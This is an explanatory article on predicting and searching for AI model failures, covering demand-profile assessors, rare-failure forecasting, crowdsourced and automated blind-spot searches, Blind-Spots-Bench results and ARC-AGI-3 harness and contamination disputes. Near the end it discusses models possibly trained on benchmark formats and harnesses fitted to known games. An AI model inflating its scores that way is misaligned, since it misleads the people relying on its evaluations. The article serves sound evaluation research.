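These figures are from the preprint, and the published AUROCs for the demand levels are the same after rounding. On familiar tasks, the trained language model distinguishes successes from failures as well as the demand levels do, but it took about 300 GPU hours per model, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the demand levels. On new tasks, the demand levels have a slightly higher AUROC and are much better calibrated.

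On new benchmarks, the AUROC for the demand levels falls to 0.75 and the calibration error rises to about 4 points. (The captions of two tables in the published supplement seem to swap this result with the one for new tasks.) Zhou and colleagues report that the other two assessors drop much further. The AUROC falls most for reasoning models. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, for instance, it falls from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.67 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, and from 0.88 to 0.80 for GPT-4o.

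They blame gaps in the data, since some benchmarks combine demands in ways no other benchmark does, and few questions are hard enough to challenge the best models. The shortage of hard questions has presumably worsened, because current models are far ahead of o1, the strongest model they tested.

Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe* claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models like GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. That figure is probably the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.88. The supplement gives the number of questions in each range of predicted success. These counts imply an accuracy of about 83% for GPT-4o if one predicts success whenever its estimated chance is above 50% and the predictions are calibrated, as they nearly are. Predicting success on every question would be right 71% of the time.

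A much simpler assessor also comes fairly close to the one using the full profile. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. An assessor using only this rating reached an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new tasks and new benchmarks. An assessor with only atypicality, volume and the chance of guessing wrong reached 0.74 on familiar tasks. So failures are predictable largely because of general difficulty and question format. The full profile improves prediction, but on new benchmarks it adds only about 0.05 to the AUROC.

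The profile is more impressive at explaining uneven results. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 61.8% on the easy half of a set of olympiad problems and 13.3% on the hard half. The hard half has many more questions at level 4 in reasoning, close to the model's ability, where its success curve is steepest. The curve therefore predicts a large drop, though someone who saw only the two scores might have suspected a peculiar gap.

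### How much work an assessor can approve

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a predictable system can be safer than a more accurate one. In their example, one self-driving system always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, and another does better overall but fails at random. A driver can take over from the first system at night but can't tell when the second will fail.

Pacchiardi and colleagues score each model together with an assessor. Scoring the assessor alone would favour a model that always fails, because its failures are perfectly predictable. The assessor rejects questions where the model's predicted chance of success is below a threshold, and the model answers the rest. Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy on the remaining questions but leaves fewer of them. The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions the assessor can accept while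 keeping the model's error rate on them below a set limit, such as 5%, 10% or 20%.

PredictaBoard provides the results of 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro. For 38 of those models, it also has results on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Developers train their assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and test them on the rest. They then use BIG-Bench Hard to measure how well the assessors do on unfamiliar questions.

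The figures below are rough estimates of how large the region would be for Zhou and colleagues' demand-level assessor, based on their counts of predictions. The estimates assume that the assessor's predictions are calibrated and spread evenly within each ten-point range.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accepted at 5% error | Accepted at 10% error | Accepted at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
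| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 35% | 62% | 86% |
| o1 | 84% | 55% | 86% | 100% |

A user who can tolerate a 5% error rate could give GPT-4o about a third of the questions. The share is larger for o1 because it answers more questions correctly, even though its AUROC on familiar tasks is lower (0.85 against 0.88). A user who can tolerate a 20% error rate could use o1 without an assessor.

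These estimates apply only to familiar tasks. On new benchmarks the calibration error is about 4 points. If all of it were overconfidence on the accepted questions, a planned error rate of 5% would become 9%. The 5% limit is also an average over all the questions the assessor accepts. If one question in 50 is of a kind that the model always fails, the assessor could accept every question of that kind and still keep the overall error rate below 5%.

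### Failures too rare for a test set

A developer may run a thousand test prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions. A failure that affects one prompt in 100,000 will probably not occur in the test, but it will occur many times after release. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) analyses a method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that estimates the rate of such failures by extrapolating from the k largest failure scores in the test set.

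The score has to measure how close the model came to failing, since a list of passes contains nothing to extrapolate from. It could be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to the prompt. A textbook calculation from the statistics of extreme values shows how this kind of extrapolation can work. Suppose k of n test scores exceed a high threshold u, by an average of β. If the share of prompts falls off exponentially above the threshold, then

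share of prompts with a score above s ≈ (k/n) × e^(−(s − u)/β)

Among N prompts after release, the worst score should be near the point where this share equals 1/N:

s = u + β × ln(kN/n)

Suppose the model's chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000 on ten of 1,000 test prompts, by a factor of two on average. On a scale of powers of ten, u is −4 and β is 0.3. The worst test prompt should then have a failure chance of about 1 in 2,000. For a million prompts, the formula gives s = −4 + 0.3 × ln(10,000) = −1.24, so the worst prompt should have a failure chance of about 6%, more than 100 times that of the worst test prompt.

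The 2026 paper finds that the method of Jones and colleagues tends to predict too many failures in typical cases. The textbook version does too, because a small overestimate of β raises the forecast more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If the ten scores give a β of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.3, the forecast for the worst prompt rises from 6% to 48%. If they give 0.2, it falls to 0.7%. The average of those two forecasts is about 24%, four times too high, even though the average β is correct. Predicting too many failures is safer than predicting too few, since it makes a developer too careful.

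The forecast can also be too low if the test set misses a rare kind of prompt on which the model often fails. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 50,000. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast will be the same as if they didn't exist. A million prompts will include about 20 of them, each with a 100% chance of failure, even though the forecast for the worst prompt was 6%.

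The paper's remedy is to add a term to the model's training, the forecastability loss, which rewards the model for having failures that can be forecast from a small test set. In two small experiments, a password game for a language model and a simple grid world for a reinforcement learning agent, this substantially reduced the forecast error without making the models worse at their main task. Neither experiment is close to the scale of a commercial chatbot.

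### Could 18 abilities reveal one bad cipher shift?

GPT-4 decoded 76% of sentences written with each letter shifted by 3 places, but fewer than 3% of those with a shift of 2. A demand profile would probably not have predicted this difference, because both versions of the task need the same reasoning, attention, knowledge and time. Only their atypicality levels could differ, since a shift of 2 is rarer, but that rubric has just a few levels to cover every question from the most common to the unique. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two very similar phrasings of a question would typically get the same levels even if the model answers them differently.

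An assessor has to make the same prediction for questions with the same profile. If its training data contained equal numbers of messages with shifts of 2 and 3, its best prediction for both would be just under 40%. This prediction would be calibrated over the whole set but far from the true rate for either shift. If the data contained only messages with a shift of 3, it would predict about 76% for a shift of 2 too.

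Suppose GPT-4o did rate the shift of 2 one level higher for atypicality. In the formula that needs no training, one of the 18 probabilities might then drop from 73% to 50%, which would lower the geometric mean of all 18 by only about 2%, for instance from 80% to 78%. A trained assessor can give atypicality more weight, but it learns that weight from thousands of other questions, and only a very unusual rule would turn one extra level into a drop from 76% to 3%.

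A more basic problem is that the success curves assume a model does worse as demands rise, but blind spots can occur where demands are low. On the curve, these failures look like noise at the easy end. They also barely affect the assessor's measured calibration. If the assessor gave a 95% chance of success to 20 questions that the model always fails, the calibration error over 16,108 questions would rise by at most 0.12 percentage points.

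An assessor would probably fail to flag the car wash question for the same reason. Like the question about walking to a coffee shop, it takes a little everyday knowledge and a short piece of reasoning, so the assessor would have little basis for predicting success on one and failure on the other.

An assessor that reads the full text could learn that "a shift of 2" makes failure more likely, but only if its training record includes failures on that shift. Extrapolating from the worst scores has the same weakness, because a test set with only common shifts would contain no near-failures on rare ones. Broad features carry over to new tasks but merge cases that the model handles differently, and more specific features can separate those cases only after someone has collected examples of them.

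A developer could fix the cipher case by adding a rubric for how often the exact task appears in web text. The assessor could then learn to expect failure on rare shifts, including some not in its training data. But the developer would first have to suspect that frequency matters even for a task with a fixed procedure. McCoy and colleagues got that idea from analysing how the model was trained.

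## Searching for blind spots no one has listed

A developer who has no particular weakness in mind can test a model on random questions. If the model fails on a region that holds a share p of all inputs, n random tests miss the region completely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a region that holds 0.1% of inputs, a 95% chance of at least one hit takes 2,995 random tests. One hit doesn't reveal a pattern, and a 95% chance of at least three takes about 6,300 tests. If the model also gets 5% of other questions wrong, those tests will contain about 315 other errors. Someone would have to notice that about six of the 321 wrong answers have something in common.

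### Paying people to find confident errors

The problem is worse when nobody knows the right answers in advance. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes a company that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the company's classifier is 95% accurate on both kinds of page, people would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless. Those pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it had flagged.

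Companies often check the pages on which the classifier is least certain. This finds more errors per page, but only where low confidence already signals a possible error. So Attenberg and colleagues paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to look for errors the classifier made with high confidence.

Their first design paid a small fee for each submission and up to 50 cents for each error. Players had to wait for a human judge, sometimes for hours, so the researchers began to show the classifier's verdict immediately. Players then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version worked like this:

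1. The player looks for one kind of error, such as hate speech that the classifier passes as harmless.
2. The system shows the classifier's verdict, and the player decides whether to submit the page.
3. A trusted judge labels the page.
4. If the classifier was wrong, the payment rises with its confidence, up to 50 cents.

For hate speech, the classifier mislabeled 27% of the pages that players submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless.

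These errors also had something in common. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to separate the missed offensive pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones, and it did well on players' finds that it hadn't seen. If the errors had been isolated oddities, the model would have had little to learn from them.

The percentages probably overstate how well the method works, because players saw the verdict before submitting and nobody counted the pages they rejected. Players also find only the errors they think to look for. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that gives people a starting point. It learns simple rules that approximate how the classifier reaches its confident predictions, then asks workers to find exceptions to a rule.

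### Exploring groups of confident answers

If a developer already has a large pool of inputs, an algorithm can choose which ones a person should check. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that are not black. Colour separates the two perfectly in training, so the classifier may confidently label a white dog as a cat. Their method has four steps:

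1. Keep the inputs to which the classifier gives one chosen label, such as "cat", with confidence above 65%.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
3. Have a person check one input from every group.
4. Keep choosing the group with the highest score, and check another of its inputs at random.

In a simplified form, the score of group i is

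share of errors so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of checks in the group and n is the total. The second term is large for groups with few checks. Suppose ten checks in group A have found four errors and three checks in group B have found none. A scores 0.40 + 0.72 = 1.12 and B scores 0 + 1.31, so the algorithm checks B again. After two more correct labels in B, A has the higher score. (The full method also subtracts the cost of each check and discounts old results as a group runs out of unchecked inputs.)

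On the pictures of cats and dogs, the algorithm repeatedly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and checked fewer white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. Across the four datasets, the errors were concentrated in certain groups. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they spread over the groups, was 32–37% lower than when Lakkaraju and colleagues filled groups of the same sizes at random.

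The researchers created the gap themselves in three of the four datasets by removing examples from the training data, which guaranteed that there was something to find. The method also assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters, and it can't find errors outside the pool. If the features described only the topic, the car wash question would fall in a group with many other questions about short trips. The obvious answer is right for most of those, so a few checks would make the whole group look safe.

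### Changing one feature of a solved problem

A tester can also start from a problem the model solves and change one thing. The kiwi problem that Mitchell uses as an example comes from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, who worked with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They proceeded as follows:

1. Take 100 problems and replace the names and numbers with variables.
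2. Set a range for each variable and any necessary conditions, for example that a division must give a whole number.
3. Have a program fill in 50 versions of each problem and calculate the answers.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the originals and on the new versions.

They tested 25 models. Accuracy stayed close to the original level when only names changed, fell more when numbers changed, and fell again with each additional clause in the problem. It fell most when the added clause sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as the remark about small kiwis. Phi-3-mini's accuracy dropped by more than 65% in that case. Some models barely recovered even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

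Adding an irrelevant clause is a better controlled test than adding a step to the calculation, because the clause leaves the calculation unchanged, while an extra step makes the problem harder for people too. Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread of scores as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. But the scores of a model with a fixed 80% chance of solving every question would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18 points, so chance could explain the whole spread. Chance is a weaker explanation for why 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on typical new versions. The models may have seen the originals in training.

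Controlled variation can show what causes a failure, which a list of wrong answers can't. Li and colleagues used it when they varied the distance to the car wash. The method is limited because someone has to choose which feature to change, and the search stays close to existing problems.

### Slice discovery and automatic test generation

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable feature, and slice discovery programs look for slices on which a model does badly. One approach compares models. *FailureScope* (2026) records which of 18 models fail each of 1,253 hard tasks, then groups tasks with similar records. This produced 25 groups, many of which span several benchmarks. The failure records were more useful for grouping than the wording of the tasks. But tasks that all 18 models fail have identical records, so this method would group the models' shared blind spots together even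 if they had different causes.

Other programs write new questions as they go. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, adapt Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine. It runs as follows:

1. Test the model on questions from an existing benchmark.
2. Choose between looking for a new topic and looking near an earlier question.
3. Select an earlier question to build on, favouring those whose variants the model often failed and those with few variants so far.
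4. Have another model write a new question and establish the answer, with the help of web search and Python.
5. Test the model on the question, update the counts and repeat from step 2.
6. Group the failures by subject and by what went wrong. Then have a model compare typical failures with similar questions that the tested model got right, and describe the weakness.

Step 3 balances failure rate against uncertainty with a formula much like the one for choosing groups of pictures. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, at an average cost of less than $0.10 each. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% to 46% of them, depending on the starting benchmark, and the small Llama-3.1-8B failed 71% to 90%. DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on these questions formed ten clusters, while its failures on existing benchmarks formed four.

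The search steers towards failures, so the failure rates don't estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use. The number of clusters is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that writes many variants of one failed question will naturally produce small, tight clusters. Even so, for the five models in one comparison, between 32% and 50% of the failures didn't fit into any cluster.

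Many of the failures would also not be blind spots, because the search rewards any wrong answer, even when the question looks hard or the model expressed doubt. One cluster, for example, concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics difficult enough that a user should already be careful. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, which creates some risk of circularity, although Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and the judgments. The 12 models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini but no leading model from 2026.

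A program's description of a weakness is only a hypothesis, and a developer who relies on a mistaken one would fix the wrong thing. *TRUE* (2026) tests such descriptions with controlled changes. It adds the suspected cause to problems the model solved, removes or simplifies it in problems the model failed, and recalculates the right answers where necessary. If the model then fails the first set and solves the second, the link between the suspected cause and the failures is more than a coincidence.

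### What students found for *Blind-Spots-Bench*

None of these automatic methods checks that a question looks easy to people. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate AI course in October 2025 for five questions each that seem easy to people but that leading chatbots got wrong. The students submitted about 287 questions. The researchers removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that were too hard for people, and clarified the wording of others, leaving 235.

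Just under half of the questions use only text, 18% require the model to interpret an image, and 36% require it to create one. Each question has a reference solution that lists the conditions for a correct answer and the common mistakes. Models made four attempts at every question with a written answer, without tools unless stated otherwise.

The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy on these questions. A few questions belong to two types.

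| Type of task | Questions | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant context | 7 | 100% |
| Logical reasoning | 17 | 90% |
| Arithmetic | 22 | 89% |
| Geometry and graphs | 11 | 84% |
| Manipulating characters | 32 | 82% |
| World knowledge | 13 | 81% |
| Spatial reasoning | 16 | 73% |
| Satisfying several constraints | 7 | 61% |
| Counting things in an image | 21 | 51% |
| Recognising attributes and patterns | 6 | 25% |

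Counting was hard for every model. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at just under 60%. Some of the other types have only six or seven questions, so one question can move a score by 14 points or more. The perfect score on irrelevant context suggests that the kiwi result from 2024 no longer describes every model, but that score is based on only seven questions.

Access to Python did not always help with tasks such as counting letters. It raised GLM-5.1's accuracy on text questions by 7.6 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 5.3. Models often wrote correct code but made mistakes with the input, such as miscopying a string. A developer should therefore test a model with the same tools its users will have.

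### Reading the four attempts

The open model GLM-5.2 answered 73.8% of the text questions correctly on average and solved 84.3% of them at least once in four attempts. If every attempt had an independent 26.2% chance of error, it would have solved 1 − 0.262⁴, or 99.5%, at least once. The 15.7% of questions it never solved account for 15.7 of its 26.2 percentage points of error, or about 60% of its errors.

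The last two columns below are calculated in the same way from the results of Santelmo and colleagues.

| Model | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Expected if errors were independent | Share of errors on questions never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 89.8% | 99.9% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 90.7% | 99.9% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9% | 90.7% | 99.8% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.8% | 84.3% | 99.5% | 60% |
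| GPT-oss-20b | 52.3% | 67.6% | 94.8% | 68% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had slightly more questions that it solved in at least one attempt. Asking again therefore helps more with GPT-5.4, because more of its errors vary from one attempt to the next.

Four failures don't prove that a model always fails. A model with a 20% chance of solving a question will miss it four times in a row 41% of the time. The model may also have given four different wrong answers, or no answer at all, which Santelmo and colleagues counted as an error. Either would give a user some warning. The 60% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the errors that come from blind spots, and it also includes any errors caused by faulty questions.

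### False findings

Any collection of questions chosen because a model failed them will include some that it failed by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on each of 950 questions and always fails another 50. If it attempts each question once, it will fail about 98, nearly half of them by chance. Testing it again on those 98 removes nearly all of the chance failures, leaving about 52 questions, including the 50 it always fails.

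Selection also distorts comparisons between models. The students mainly tried to defeat two leading chatbots, so the questions may be unfairly hard for those two and may miss the weaknesses of others.

Nobody measured whether the questions in *Blind-Spots-Bench* are easy for people, either. One example asks for three non-zero integers that satisfy an equation full of logarithms and exponentials, which simplifies to a⁹ + b⁹ = c⁹. No such integers exist, but a person has to simplify the equation and remember Fermat's Last Theorem to see this. A system that does advanced mathematics should be able to answer this question, but most people would get it wrong.

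Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. In another example, someone draws a white marble from a bag of two, and the task is to find the probability that the other marble is white. The probability is 1/2 if a coin toss decided the colour of each marble, and 2/3 if the bag was equally likely to hold zero, one or two white marbles. The question doesn't specify how the bag was filled, so a solution that accepted only one of these numbers would penalise the other defensible answer every time.

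Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 keys are wrong, they can explain at most 20 of a model's 300 errors, but they could explain 20 of a better model's 30 errors. Repeating the questions doesn't expose the wrong keys. As a safeguard, Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This catches many wrong keys and keeps the questions that nearly every model really does get wrong.

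A faulty grader can have the same effect. Santelmo and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to compare answers with the reference solutions. Its decisions matched human judgments on 96.6% of 88 written answers and 90.9% of 66 images. Of the 47 written answers that people judged correct, it marked one wrong. At that rate, grading mistakes would account for less than two of GLM-5.2's 26 points of error. The check covers only the grader, because a person who trusts a wrong reference solution will make the same mistake as the model.

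### A worked test plan

A developer can combine these methods. Suppose a company is building an assistant that helps customers book repairs and alterations. Most models handled the car wash question badly because they overlooked that the car had to be at the car wash. The assistant might make a similar mistake about time. The earliest appointment is nearly always the best, so the assistant may recommend it even when the item to be repaired or altered won't have arrived yet.

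A test question could describe a suit that will arrive on Friday and a tailor who is free on Wednesday or the following Monday. The customer wants the trousers shortened as soon as possible, and the right answer is Monday. In the matched control the suit arrived last week, so the right answer is Wednesday. Only one clause differs, and a model that always recommends waiting will fail the control. The test then has six steps:

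1. Write down the prediction before running anything, for example that accuracy will be at least 20 points lower on the test questions than on the controls.
2. Write 60 pairs with different objects and services. Have two people answer them without seeing the key, and replace any pair on which they disagree with the key or with each other.
3. Run each question five times with the product's real system prompt and tools, which gives 600 answers.
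4. After each answer, ask the model for its chance of being right, and record any warning it gave.
5. Count how often the model solved each question, and recheck the questions it never solved.
6. Describe what those questions have in common, then test the description on fresh variants.

Suppose the model gets 97% of the control answers right. Of the 60 test questions, it always solves 36, never solves 14 and sometimes solves ten, with 25 errors in 50 attempts at those ten. Its accuracy on the test questions is 205 out of 300, or 68%, so the prediction is correct. The 14 questions it never solves account for 70 of its 95 errors.

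On rechecking, two of the 14 turn out to be ambiguous because the tailor could start from measurements alone, which leaves 12. If the model's average confidence in its answers to these 12 was 92% and it gave no warnings, they meet the conditions for a blind spot. If its confidence was 40%, they are an ordinary weakness that the company could manage by having the assistant pass such bookings to a person.

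Nine of the 12 failures involve an object that is in the post, while the model usually answers correctly when the object is at another shop. With so few examples, that could easily be a coincidence. The developer therefore writes 30 new questions about objects in the post and 30 about objects at another shop, using services that weren't in the original set. If the model consistently fails 24 of the first 30 and three of the others, the description has predicted failures on new questions, and the estimated failure rate for objects in the post is 80%, with a standard error of about 7 points. If the model fails five of the first 30 and four of the others, the developer should drop the description and look for another.

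If requests of this kind make up 0.1% of the assistant's conversations, a random sample would need about 60,000 conversations to include 60 of them. The plan finds the failure with far fewer tests, but it doesn't measure how many customers will encounter it. To measure that, the developer has to count such requests in real conversations. It also helps to keep some of the new questions unpublished so they can be a fair test of the next version of the model.

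## Whether blind spots close as models improve

Many well-known failures disappear when a new model comes out. The claim that a blind spot has closed can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence: that a documented failure no longer occurs, that the weakness behind it is gone, or that the model has fewer undocumented weaknesses.

A tester can check whether a listed failure persists by rerunning the published question several times with the same instructions and tools. Checking for the underlying weakness requires new variants of the question with matched controls, because a model might learn to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up and still advise walking to have new tyres put on a car.

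Counting unlisted weaknesses is harder. Ecologists have a similar problem with fish in a lake, so they mark one catch, release it, and see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. If two teams independently find a and b weaknesses in a model, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with five on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain unlisted. If both teams look in the obvious places, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one weakness.

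### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The ARC Prize Foundation builds puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

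The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them finished all its levels without having seen it before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48%.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and a model needs a, the model earns about

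(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. It earns nothing for a level it doesn't finish. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the total, so a model that finished only the first level of every game, at human speed, would score 6.7%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, which Strands Agents, a maker of software for AI agents, cites as the model's score without extra software. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These official scores come from hidden games that are harder than the 25 public ones.

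Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is. If a model went from using three times as many actions as people on every level to matching them, its score would rise from 11% to 100%. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally finishes in about as few actions as people do. So most of the rise probably comes from games that models previously failed to understand.

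Anyone watching can see that the level hasn't ended, so these failures are not blind spots in the full sense. The games show how fast a gap in ability can close, but that speed may not apply to errors that nobody notices.

### What the model remembers between moves

ARC Prize also reported that Astra scored 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, the model can keep notes of its choice, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

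| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning generally helped with the Standard harness and made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again before every move, and longer reasoning can partly make up for that. However, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it wrote its thinking into the visible reply, which this harness can preserve.

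Most of the points Astra lost on the Standard harness therefore seem to come from forgetting. An earlier experiment also suggests that keeping track of the past was much of the difficulty. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) used an untrained program that recorded the states it had visited and systematically explored the rest. It solved a median of 30 of 52 levels in a preview of the benchmark, well ahead of agents built on leading language models.

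Memory was not enough for weaker models to score well, though. When OpenAI retained the reasoning of its older GPT-5.6 Sol and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored above 96% on harder games with the same kind of help.

Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%, so the newer model accounts for about 55 points of the difference. Changing Astra's harness adds the other 37 points.

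ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage with its own notes. OpenAI responds that its products retain reasoning and use compaction, so a test without these features underrates what customers get. OpenAI's argument is better for predicting a product's failures, because the test should match the product. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it did, the Standard scores also did not compare the companies' models on entirely equal terms.

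Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. These are probably Provider Adapter scores, so they shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%. The Brazilian site TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) that users were complaining about GPT-6.2's failures despite its perfect score.

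### Why a gap closes

A gap can close for several reasons, and fresh variants of the failed task help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What fresh variants would show |
|---|---|
| Training on publicised failures | Accuracy falls as the variants become less like the known examples |
| General improvement | Variants improve about as much as the known examples, and so do unrelated tasks |
| Longer reasoning | Variants improve, but the gain shrinks when the model has to answer at once |
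| Tools | Variants improve only when the model has the tool and uses it correctly |
| A different harness | The same model passes or fails depending on the software around it |

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that AI models have been trained, deliberately or not, on its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Both require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Language models receive the colours as digits. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This matched the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

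A developer can prepare a model for a secret test without seeing its puzzles. A model can invent millions of similar puzzles and try to solve them, and a program can check the solutions. Training on the correct solutions then gives the model so much practice with the format that even a new puzzle closely resembles ones it has seen.

A stricter test also changes the format, from grid puzzles to games. Several smaller models that do well on the puzzles score close to zero on the games.

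| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

This would be expected if the smaller models had learned the puzzle format without becoming good at unfamiliar tasks in general. But the games also require exploration and memory over many moves, and those demands alone could explain the low scores.

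Software can also be fitted too closely to known examples. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other public games that the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Someone who tested only the first game would have concluded that the harness had fixed the weakness. One entrant in an ARC Prize contest also found that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard scores.

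Tools account for less of the improvement, at least on the questions that students collected for *Blind-Spots-Bench*. When Santelmo and colleagues gave 11 models access to Python, accuracy on text questions rose for eight and fell for three, with an average gain of about three percentage points.

### Slower progress with images and objects

The students collected their questions in October 2025, so later models' results show how far the failures have persisted. The table compares two older models with their successors. The counts of questions a model never solved in four attempts are calculated from rounded percentages.

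| Model | Text accuracy | Text questions never solved | Accuracy on questions about images | Image questions never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 19 of 108 | 37.8% | 21 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 11 of 108 | 58.7% | 11 of 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 25 of 108 | 36.0% | 24 of 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 10 of 108 | 66.9% | 10 of 43 |

GPT-5 was already available when the students looked for questions that leading chatbots got wrong, yet it answered 70.6% of the text questions correctly. Some of the original failures may have been bad luck, and others may have come from a different model or setting. So 70.6% is the right starting point for measuring GPT-5.5's progress. Assuming that GPT-5 failed every question would make the improvement look far larger.

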